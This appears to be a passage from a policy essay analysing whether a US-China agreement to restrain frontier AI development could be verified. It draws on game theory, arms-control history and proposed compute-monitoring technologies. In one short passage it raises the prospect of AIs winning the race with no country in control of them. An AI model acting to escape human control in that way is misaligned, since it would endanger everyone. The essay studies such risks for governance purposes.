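A lone winner may also not be able to benefit from its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war with China, and then intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses. This doubt lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence less than one might expect. If an undetected breakout had a one in ten chance of yielding 100, and otherwise led to an open race, it would still be worth 10.9 on average, and deterring it would require an 85 percent chance of detection.

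### Danger that the cheat shares

The commenter who proposed limits on data centers also objected that the AIs might win the race, with no country in control of them. A country that cheated would then lose along with everyone else. In Gan's formula, this removes the temptation to cheat on a compliant rival once the risk from a lone advance passes 34 percent. At 40 percent, for example, the payoff from cheating, T, is 2.2, below the 2.5 from mutual restraint.

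*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that in the real race, each side could prefer to refrain if the other refrains and to advance if the other advances. Verification is still useful in such a race because it can reassure each side that the other is refraining. At a 40 percent risk, the payoff from refraining while the rival advances falls to 0.4, and a state should refrain only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival is refraining too.

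Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to pause or to race, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They vary how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. If it is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is less bad, each prefers a joint pause to a joint race but fears that the other will take advantage. If it is less bad still, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In some cases, the leader pauses and the laggard gambles on overtaking it. When winning is worth less relative to losing, a joint pause becomes stable at a lower severity of catastrophe.

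Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, and cite open letters from researchers and public opinion polls. These are weak evidence about the few officials who would decide on a breakout. The essay's author makes a related point in reply to the commenter: the states that cheat on a pause will tend to be the most reckless. Gan's formula supports this. A government that puts the risk of a lone advance at 20 percent still has a T of 3.2 and still needs deterring, whatever its rival believes. A government that accepts the 40 percent figure will also be tempted if it values control at more than six times survival (Gan assumes four times). The temptation disappears at every valuation of control only when the perceived risk reaches about 55 percent.

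### Terms that leave the first defector little ahead

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie approach the problem through the design of the agreement. They propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or restrict what it may do. They then ask how much defecting first would improve a state's chance of winning the race.

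In their model, the existing balance of power is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth U, and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first defector would otherwise win with probability w, the agreement is stable when

U(1 − d)w < 1.

With U = 1.5 and d = 10 percent, cooperation is stable as long as w is below 74 percent. With U = 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, barely above the 50 percent chance each of two equal rivals would have in an open race. Once U passes 2.2, equal rivals would rather race from the start than cooperate. So if restraint means giving up a vast prize, states won't sign, and better verification would not change that.

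Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, chips provide proof of what they have been used for but do not block forbidden work. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block such work, and all or most of the parties must sign any change to the rules. But if one state finds a way around the rules, its rival's chips are still locked, and the cheating state can extend its lead while the rival works out how to unlock them. The cheating state might even refuse to sign the update that would do so. Under a verification-based agreement, the rival can respond as soon as it detects the violation, so w stays closer to 50 percent. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification-based agreements to be more stable overall.

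The same freedom to respond is also a risk, because both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips and a collapse of the agreement could set off a sudden and very dangerous race. In the model, this danger favors stability, since a higher d makes defection less attractive, but that would help little if the agreement failed anyway. The model may also understate the temptation to defect. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which makes entering a race less frightening than it is in the model.

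They make an exception for violations that could be decisive within a very short time. In that case a ruleset would be safer, because it blocks the forbidden work from the start. But if verification were close to real time, the exception would apply only if the decisive step took just hours, which they did not find plausible in April 2025. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a state could win before anyone noticed, and tentatively suggests that rival nations develop the technology jointly so that none crosses the decisive level alone.

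### What the pessimists would have to show

Evidence can't settle whether a government ought to minimize its worst regret. The last-round argument doesn't rest on evidence either, but it applies only if punishment comes too late. The other premises are empirical: that some level of capability gives a lasting lead, that a state can reach that level before its rival can detect the attempt and respond, and that governments value this lead far above what restraint would preserve and don't expect that the attempt would destroy them.

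The argument depends most on its premise about speed and secrecy. At T = 10, with C and R fixed, a 12-month window requires 0.15 findings a month, but a one-month window requires 1.8. If a breakout takes a year and uses data centers that inspectors or satellites can find, deterrence is possible even when the prize is large, provided that monitoring is cheap enough. But a breakout that takes a few weeks on hardware the treaty permits may defeat the agreement even with the modest payoffs in Gan's example.

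## The view that adequate inspection gives away too much

Gan's monitoring cost of 27 per unit leaves out another drawback of inspection. Inspectors who can find a secret training run inside a data center will usually learn other things there, some of which would help their government in a race or a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. If they are right, Washington and Beijing could know exactly which inspections would deter a breakout and still have good reason to refuse them.

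### Two limits on openness

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, A and B, which bargain in each period over how to divide something worth 1. A either makes B an offer or takes a costly action that ends the game, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. After an offer, B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed. It then accepts or rejects the offer, and if it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once and strengthens B permanently. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. When B is closed, τ depends on A's own satellites and spies. Inspections or overflights raise τ, but they may also improve A's prospects in a conflict.

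Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. It stays closed because A would exploit any weakness it saw, by attacking or by offering less. B doesn't need to hide the arming, since A expects it anyway.

In a deal, A makes better offers and B refrains from arming. The transparency requirement is that B must not gain by cheating in secret. In slightly simplified notation, this means

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

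The right side is B's temptation. W is B's expected payoff once it is armed, and V is its expected payoff after the deal collapses. B gains the difference with probability λ, one period later, and gives up k to try. The left side is the penalty. G is the two states' total gain from having a deal, which is the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because success is public, or if it fails and A notices. Solving for τ gives the lowest detection probability that deters cheating.

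Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10, and an attempt costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten. Suppose also that without a deal A would put up with B's repeated attempts. A deal saves the cost of those attempts, so G is about 0.53. A must then be able to detect 29 percent of failed attempts if W exceeds V by 3, and 71 percent if W exceeds V by 5.

The security requirement sets a ceiling. Let E(τ) be what A would get from a conflict with a B that is open enough to give A a detection probability of τ. If E(τ) is too high, A will use what it has learned instead of keeping the deal. B could also walk away, by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The deal has to give each state at least what it could get by leaving, and the two shares cannot add up to more than there is to divide, so

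1 + δE(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The 1 represents the current period, which the two states have already settled. E rises with τ, so the inequality sets a maximum safe level of openness. No deal exists when deterrence requires more openness than is safe. B then refuses the inspections that A needs, because A cannot credibly promise not to exploit them.

In a simple version with the running payoffs, the range of detection probabilities that supports an agreement can quickly disappear. Suppose a state could break the agreement openly and race with whatever its inspectors had learned. This knowledge would add vq to its race payoff of 1.0, where q is the detection probability that the inspections provide. The state will keep the agreement only if 1.0 + vq is at most 2.5, so q can be no higher than 1.5/v. But q must also be at least about 32 percent to deter the inspected state from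 cheating.

| Value in a race of what perfect inspection would reveal (v) | Highest safe detection probability | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | Yes |
| 4 | 38% | Yes, with little to spare |
| 6 | 25% | No |

Agreement becomes impossible once v passes 4.7. This version is slightly too pessimistic because it ignores that exposure would make the race worse for the inspected state, and so make that state more afraid of discovery. Coe and Vaynman's full model includes this effect.

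### If inspection revealed only compliance

Surprisingly, Coe and Vaynman find that if E does not rise with τ at all, a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating is, and monitoring never has to be perfect. In the numerical example above, A would need to detect only 88 percent of failed attempts even if arming would win B everything in dispute.

Their reasoning starts from perfect monitoring. If B cheats under such a deal, it arms as fast as it would have without one. A sees this at once and takes as long to respond as it would have anyway. Neither state therefore loses any military advantage by signing, and both save the expense of arming and responding. Since both are strictly better off, the deal can survive somewhat imperfect monitoring.

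This directly challenges the pessimists, who think that a large enough prize rules out agreement. The running payoffs are consistent with Coe and Vaynman's view up to a point, since the required detection probability stays below 100 percent for any finite T. But the corollary assumes that monitoring is free to operate, and at Gan's illustrative price a large prize can make it unaffordable. The corollary also assumes short periods, so that an attempt to arm seldom succeeds before the other state has a chance to see it. If a state could complete a breakout between instrument readings, the proof would not apply.

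An AI pause would also bind both sides, whereas in the main model only B can arm. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and monitor each other. Some imperfect level of monitoring again always supports a deal when there is no trade-off, but when there is one, no deal is possible if either state has too much to hide.

### Saddam Hussein's palaces

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to find out whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003.

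Washington had good reason to want thorough inspections. Iraq had hidden its progress towards a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War, and it then concealed most of its biological program for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Some scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman disagree, pointing out that American investigators searched the country at modest cost after the 2003 invasion, even during an insurgency.

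But the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign of guilt.

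The recordings are strong evidence of Iraq's motive because the speakers were not addressing a foreign audience. They also show that refusing inspection can be poor evidence of cheating, since a compliant government may have other reasons to refuse.

Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This is much harder to establish, since it assumes that Washington wanted to remove Saddam mainly because of the weapons. Inspections would also have had to continue indefinitely, given Iraq's plans for the period after sanctions.

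### An X-ray machine at the factory gate

The talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles offer a closer comparison, because the parties and the weapons stayed the same while the proposed inspections changed. The missiles sat on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the inspectors would also study its permitted weapons.

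As an agreement came closer, American officials began to consider how Soviet inspectors would use the same rights in the United States. Critics in Washington called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. More seriously, it would have exposed stealth technology and radar, and the CIA recommended doing without inspections.

A single Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the 1987 treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would permit. The two missiles looked alike from outside and had identical first stages. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister, but that would also have revealed the design of the permitted missile. In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor a factory's exits, and the laboratory later built a full-scale demonstration site. The eventual solution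 was an X-ray sensor at the gate that measured the second stage through the canister. Under the treaty, each side could permanently monitor the gate of one factory, and both accepted several kinds of shorter inspection elsewhere. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about what they had to protect. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, General Akhromeyev objected that inspectors in Europe would discover how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. The political members outvoted him. They had concluded that military secrecy mostly hid incompetence, and that exposing it would embarrass the officers responsible without much affecting the balance of power.

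Both changes made inspection seem less dangerous to the decision-makers, and a deal followed, as the theory predicts. The sensor's contribution is harder to judge, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories when the Americans wanted inspectors only at the gates. Some of those offers were probably bluffs, but they suggest that Soviet politics mattered at least as much as the sensor.

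Coe and Vaynman also study the years between the world wars and other Cold War talks, including agreements that states policed without inspections. They chose widely differing settings, which makes a coincidence less likely, but did not sample them at random. The arms races in these settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the settings were, but it does not measure how much arming the trade-off caused.

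Public negotiating positions are especially weak evidence. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe at home, confident that Moscow would refuse. Internal records are better evidence. In 1963, the year of the dispute over three inspections or seven, a paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that Moscow mainly feared revealing targets for a nuclear strike. A 1951 CIA estimate had considered the American side of the same problem and concluded that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but disclose more American secrets. Officials clearly took the trade-off seriously, but in most of these cases we can only guess whether they would have signed without it.

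### What a rival could learn in a data center

An inspector in a data center might be able to steal a finished AI model, whereas a missile's blueprint helps a rival only after years of manufacturing. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the protection of models, data and code as a condition for any acceptable scheme in their RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

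Daley lists other things that monitors could learn while checking that a training run stayed below an agreed limit. They might work out how quickly a state can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes training. The same cluster may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Inspectors who traced its cables and power supply would also have a good idea of how to sabotage it.

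Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian firms own the sites and few other secrets are nearby, and more severe in a closed society or on military property. American commercial data centers look fairly promising by this standard. Chinese ones may look less promising to Beijing, which publishes less about its armed forces and so has more secrets that inspection could reveal.

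One possible compromise follows the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. An AI agreement could similarly cover commercial data centers and exempt military ones, though a country that wanted to cheat could then put a forbidden cluster at an exempt site. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes nearly the reverse, monitoring computing power only in military AI, because wider controls could harm innovation, privacy and competitiveness. That would spare companies but send inspectors to the places where governments have the most to hide.

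### Better analysis cuts both ways

Daley argues that better software will extract more secrets from whatever inspectors collect, in reply to the many people who hope that better sensors and software will let states verify more while intruding less. Even summary reports of chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst could combine these reports and patterns with satellite images, hiring records and publications. The inspected state must also consider what a future AI system might infer from data it hands over today.

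Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear worse. A technically better monitor could therefore leave less room for an agreement.

With the running payoffs, the room for agreement shrinks only if unwanted inference improves faster than detection. Suppose that new software doubles both the detection probability that a given amount of access provides and the value of the secrets that it gives away. The two states can then halve the access and be exactly where they were, since v has not changed. Nobody has measured either rate of improvement for AI data centers, but inference can stay useful for longer. A state has little use for proof of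 a violation that arrives after the response window has closed, while a secret extracted from old records may still be valuable.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing a monitoring system to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected state check what the other side has collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited verification tasks. Daley acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this for an AI training cluster against a determined state.

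### What the two governments might accept

So far the US and Chinese governments have discussed arrangements that need no access. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The government sending a notification would choose what to disclose in it.

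A November paper by twelve American, Chinese and other researchers goes further. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) first turn the aims of an agreement into specific, checkable claims. They then discuss three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They don't regard the question of acceptable access as settled, and write that finding practical arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with officials and industry.

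One way to remove the trade-off, in principle, is a neutral inspectorate that visits the sites and reports only whether a state is complying. But both states would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other had no spies in it, and Iraq's experience with the UN teams is not encouraging. *Who Watches?*, an April 2026 comparison of inspection systems by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, nevertheless finds that international institutions play an outsized role in inspections between adversaries. For the near term, it recommends that governments oversee laboratories under bilateral agreements while the groundwork for a multilateral body proceeds.

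### Checking without looking

The more ambitious reply to Coe and Vaynman is to build the AI equivalent of the X-ray sensor. If a device confirmed compliance and revealed nothing else, v would fall to zero and their optimistic corollary would apply. Even partial success could be enough, since cutting v from 6 to 3 would raise the highest safe detection probability from 25 to 50 percent, above the 32 percent needed for deterrence.

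*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies such a device in detail. It would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. It changes if the data changes, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. The rival state would receive only the hashes. Later it could choose some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, where computers would check that the data matched the hashes and rerun the work. The rival would then learn whether the records were accurate without reading them.

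The operator also needs protection from the device. An optical splitter would copy everything sent to the rival, so the operator could confirm that the line carries only hashes. Neither state would have to rely on a processor that both trust, which matters because a capable adversary can hide a flaw in a chip during design or manufacture. Other components would rewrite the spare fields in network messages and make the messages' timing regular, since either could carry a hidden signal.

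Random challenges find false records efficiently. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one. About 383 would give the 32 percent chance needed for deterrence in the running example.

However, the device would only make it difficult to get the results of a forbidden training run out through the monitored cables. It would not stop the run itself. Somebody must also make sure that the building has no other cable or hidden transmitter, which Cankaya and colleagues leave outside their design. The rival would therefore still need people or sensors at the site, and could learn things through them that the operator would prefer to keep secret.

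*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar combination of network taps, repeated computation and physical monitoring for existing data centers. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace the repeated computation if they become practical. These are cryptographic proofs that show a claim is true without revealing anything else.

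Cryptographers have made faster progress on smaller claims. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem*, a company blog post, Offchain Labs published a method in March 2026 that cuts the time needed to prove which model answered a query from about 15 minutes to milliseconds. The method would help a customer who suspects a supplier of substituting a cheaper model, but it does not cover training, the main activity a pause would have to police.

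Physical inspection of data centers is the method that is ready today, and it is also the most revealing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance for AI companies and describes the highest, continuous checking that can withstand deception, as infeasible for now.

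| Method | What the other side would learn | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Whatever inspectors see or infer | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | What employees disclose | Could start with little preparation, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| Security features built into chips | Results of confidential checks on the chip's logs | Some features are common, but a state could probably get around them |
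| Network taps that send only hashes | Hashes and the results of spot checks | Detailed design, with prototypes of some parts |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with repeated computation | Physical readings and the results of checks | Proposal with unsolved technical problems |
| Fast proofs of which model answered a query | Whether the operator ran the promised model | Published method, for trained models only |
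| Zero-knowledge proofs for a whole data center | Only whether a claim is true | Not yet practical |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to circumvent the chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research and testing is done. The missile sensor gives some idea of how long this can take. Four years passed between the Pentagon's request to Sandia and the signing of the treaty, and American experts had to explain the technology to their Soviet counterparts in detail. Even after the treaty took effect, Moscow complained that the scanner was recording images a few centimeters larger than agreed.

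## The view that states can rely on their own intelligence

A state that can count its rival's weapons from outside does not need sensors at the rival's factories. The great powers limited battleships between the world wars without inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles without them in 1972. If satellites, intercepted messages and spies gave each government a good enough view of the other's AI development, a restraint agreement could also work without inspections, and neither side would have to worry about what inspectors might learn.

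### Battleships and missile silos

The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships. According to Coe and Vaynman, the treaties had no inspections because the powers could easily count each other's ships. A battleship was enormous and took years to build, usually in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could report it long before it went to sea. French officials agreed that it was hard to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". Espionage could not show whether a ship was slightly over the tonnage limit, but the British Admiralty thought a large excess would be obvious and a small one would not matter much.

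The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained soldiers who looked like any other civilians. Inspections could have settled doubts about these forces, as they had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it. So the powers limited the ships they could count and kept competing in other arms. The treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

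In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces but didn't reach an agreement. Eight years later, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they agreed to a similar freeze. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which had become good enough to count missiles in fixed silos. The comparison can't isolate the effect of satellites, because the Soviet Union had also caught up in numbers of missiles and had less to lose from a freeze. But the agreement clearly depended on satellites, since each government promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or deliberately hide missiles from them.

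### What spies and satellites could see of AI

A large data center is at least as conspicuous as a battleship. Daley notes that a big training run needs chips, electricity and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. But a data center that is training a forbidden model may look the same from outside as one that is serving customers. In this respect it is more like an interwar aircraft factory. Coe and Vaynman themselves expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons with a similar impact, because warships are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels.

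A broader ban can make violations easier to see. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that inspectors would not have had to distinguish tractor factories from tank factories. The cost to the civilian economy made this unrealistic. Banning every giant data center would likewise simplify intelligence agencies' work, but it would cost far more than banning certain training runs.

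*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides methods into three classes: national technical means, methods that need the other state's consent, and methods that rely on rules about hardware. It says warnings should arrive before a cheating state gains a meaningful advantage. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues for human spies in particular. It predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood agencies with noise and disinformation, making well-placed spies more valuable.

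This is a forecast about espionage in general, and doesn't show that any agency knows what is running on a rival's chips. The historical precedents are mixed. In the early 1950s American analysts were still using German photographs from the Second World War to study the Soviet Union, but according to Stanford FSI's *Spy vs. AI*, the U-2 spy plane began filling the gap within a few years. Iraq, however, hid its biological weapons program for years. How well Washington and Beijing can monitor each other's AI work is secret, so outsiders who think this monitoring is good enough for an agreement are relying mostly on analogy. Plans to deter a breakout by threatening to sabotage rival projects also depend on being able to monitor those projects.

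### Why a private warning may go unanswered

Suppose the agencies are very good. Each month Washington receives a secret report on whether Beijing is complying, and Beijing receives one on Washington. Each report is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A 90 percent chance of detection is far above the 32 percent needed for deterrence in the running example. Suppose also that each state complies after a report that the other is complying, and advances for a month after a report that it isn't.

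In the first month Washington and Beijing both comply, but Washington receives a report that Beijing has broken the rule. If Washington is already certain that Beijing is complying, it must conclude that the report is one of the 10% that are wrong, because no likelihood ratio, however high, can change a belief held with certainty.

Washington must then decide whether to retaliate anyway. Advancing against a compliant rival yields 3.2 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.7. But it raises the chance of a bad report in Beijing from 10 to 90 percent, and a bad report would lead Beijing to advance the following month, leaving Washington with 0.6 instead of 2.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.9, or 1.37, nearly twice the gain. Washington therefore does better to ignore the report and keep complying.

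The same calculation deters Washington from cheating when its intelligence suggests that Beijing is complying. That intelligence has no bearing on what Beijing has seen, so the gain from advancing and the risk of retaliation are the same whether Beijing appears to be complying or cheating. If the risk is enough to deter Washington from cheating, it is also enough to deter it from punishing Beijing for cheating. Beijing can work this out, so it expects no penalty and has no reason to comply. Washington can reason about Beijing in the same way.

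Public reports avoid the problem. Suppose both states receive the same two reports, one on each of them, and have agreed to race for a month if either report is bad. Washington may be convinced that a bad report on Beijing is a mistake. But it knows that Beijing has read the report too and will race, so its own best reply is to race. Beijing reasons the same way, so both carry out the threat even if neither thinks that anyone cheated. The threat also deters cheating, which would bring the same gain of 0.7 but make a race the next month 72 percentage points more likely, for an expected loss of 0.83 after allowing for later false alarms.

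The weakest part of the argument against private reports is its assumption that governments are sure an adversary is complying, because they rarely are. If Washington began with a 10 percent suspicion, a single bad report of this quality would raise it to 50 percent, which could make retaliation worthwhile. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, describe how the economist Tadashi Sekiguchi built an equilibrium on this idea in 1997. Each player chooses at random between grim trigger and permanent defection, so a bad signal is evidence that the other player chose permanent defection.

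Suspicion of the rival made an agreement harder to sustain in Gan's game, but here some suspicion is necessary, because without it a government would have little reason to act on a private warning. Patience usually helps cooperation, but here it causes trouble, because a government that cares a lot about the future would rather overlook one bad report than risk ending the agreement. Sekiguchi dealt with this by treating the rounds as several separate games played in rotation. With three games and a discount factor of 0.9, each game's next round is three periods away, so it has a weight of only 0.73. It is hard to imagine two governments dividing a treaty this way.

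### Cooperating on private signals

The argument also assumed that the two agencies' errors are unrelated. If both governments buy the same satellite images, their reports will nearly always match, and Washington can infer from a bad report that Beijing has probably seen one too. Mailath and Morris show that an agreement designed for public signals can still hold in this setting if each government's response depends only on the last few reports. If the reports differ in 1 percent of months, the last three all match 97 percent of the time, while the last 36 all match only 70 percent of the time. When responses depend only on the last three, each government can therefore be fairly confident of what the other is about to do.

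Under grim trigger, a state stops cooperating for good after one bad report, so its behavior depends on its entire record. In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy stops being an equilibrium even when the states' files differ only rarely. Governments would therefore have to disregard old evidence. This seems reasonable for a puzzling reading of power use, but much less so for a report that the rival trained a forbidden model last year and still has it.

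In 2002 Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki published a strategy that works even when the two states' intelligence files have nothing in common. Each state responds to its own reports at random, with probabilities that make its rival indifferent between complying and cheating, whatever the rival has seen. Neither state then needs to guess what is in the other's file, and because each is indifferent, it is willing to retaliate whenever that is the random outcome.

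If reports are right with probability p, cheating raises the chance of a bad report by 2p − 1. The odds of retaliation have to make this increase cost the cheat exactly T − C, the amount it gains. A compliant state still suffers from the 1 − p of reports that are wrong, so its average payoff is

C − (T − C)(1 − p)/(2p − 1).

*Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) gives this formula in a different notation, along with the patience the strategy requires. The running payoffs give the following results.

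| Chance that each report is right | Discount factor needed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 2.41 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 2.27 |
| 70% | 0.72 | 1.98 |
| 63% or less | None is high enough | 1.00 (open race) |

In theory, then, states lose very little by relying on fairly good private intelligence, but the strategy requires decisions that a president could hardly explain to a legislature. With a discount factor of 0.9 and reports that are right nine times in ten, a government that received evidence of a violation would restart its program with a probability of 7 percent and otherwise do nothing. Once it was racing, a report that the rival had stopped would lead it to stop with a probability of 4 percent.

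The odds also have to be exact. If the discount factor is 0.8, the 7 percent has to rise to 16, and a state that kept to 7 would give its rival a reason to cheat. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, look for equilibria that hold at every sufficiently high discount factor, so nobody has to know the exact figure. When private signals are independent, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. Nobody knows the discount factor of the American or Chinese government, and an election or a purge could change it. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, adds that small changes in how opponents behave are enough to upset equilibria that depend on exact odds.

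The most general result extends the folk theorem, which shows that patient players can sustain cooperation, to private signals. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that the theorem holds for nearly all two-player games with private signals, even without communication, provided that each player's signals can take enough different values. So private signals don't make cooperation impossible in principle. But Iwasaki and colleagues describe the strategies behind the theorem as excessively complicated, and these strategies require almost complete patience. The theorem offers little help to governments that expect a contest over AI to be settled within a few years.

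### Comparing notes

A simpler approach is for the two sides to tell each other what they have seen. In 1998 Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, showed how such reports can support cooperation. After each round the players announce their private signals, which creates a public record that both can respond to. The announcements don't have to be verifiable, but the rules must make honesty worthwhile. Otherwise, a state that wants to avoid a race may hide signs that the other side is cheating.

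*Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) describes a case in which players must exchange information to cooperate. In its most extreme example, each player's signals arrive at the same rate whether or not the other player cheats, so neither player's record alone contains any evidence of cheating. But the two records disagree ten times as often when one player cheats as when both cooperate. By exchanging messages, the players can obtain about 89 percent of the gains from full cooperation, while the only equilibrium without messages is permanent defection. This is consistent with Sugaya's theorem because the theorem lets the players become as patient as necessary, whereas their patience is fixed here.

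Players in this model do best by reporting honestly, because each player's best guess at what the other saw is what it saw itself, and mismatched reports are treated as a bad sign. A government hiding a forbidden cluster would have other information for guessing what its rival saw. If it had a good idea of what the rival's satellites could see, it could report what it expected the rival to report.

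Price-fixing cartels face a similar problem, because no court will enforce their agreements and each firm sees only its own sales. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) cites research on citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels, whose members went to great lengths to share sales figures. An American sugar cartel held weekly meetings, partly to decide whether anyone had cheated. These cases fit the theory, but cartels that keep records and hold meetings are also the ones historians can study.

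### Public and private signals in the laboratory

Aoyagi and colleagues tested the theory on 206 people at New York University, who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each game had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every round. Some players saw their partner's choices. Others received signals that were right 90 percent of the time, either shared by both partners or private. The table shows how often people cooperated in the last four games of each session.

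| What players saw | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual choices | 65% | 46% |
| Shared signals with errors | 73% | 58% |
| Private signals with errors | 61% | 46% |

Players did best with shared signals, but the 12-point advantage over private ones across all rounds was not statistically significant. They did no worse with private signals than with perfect information. They managed this without the finely tuned probabilities of Ely and Välimäki's strategy, which requires a stronger response to noisy signals than to perfect ones. The players responded less strongly to noisy signals and tended to let a single bad one pass.

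Real players are evidently more forgiving than the argument about the drawer assumes, and perhaps less certain of one another. But a later experiment, *Private Monitoring Revisited*, found more cooperation with public signals than with private ones only when cooperation was costly relative to its benefits. When breakout is valuable, states likewise give up a lot by showing restraint, relative to what they gain from it, so private monitoring could do more harm in an AI agreement than the New York results suggest.

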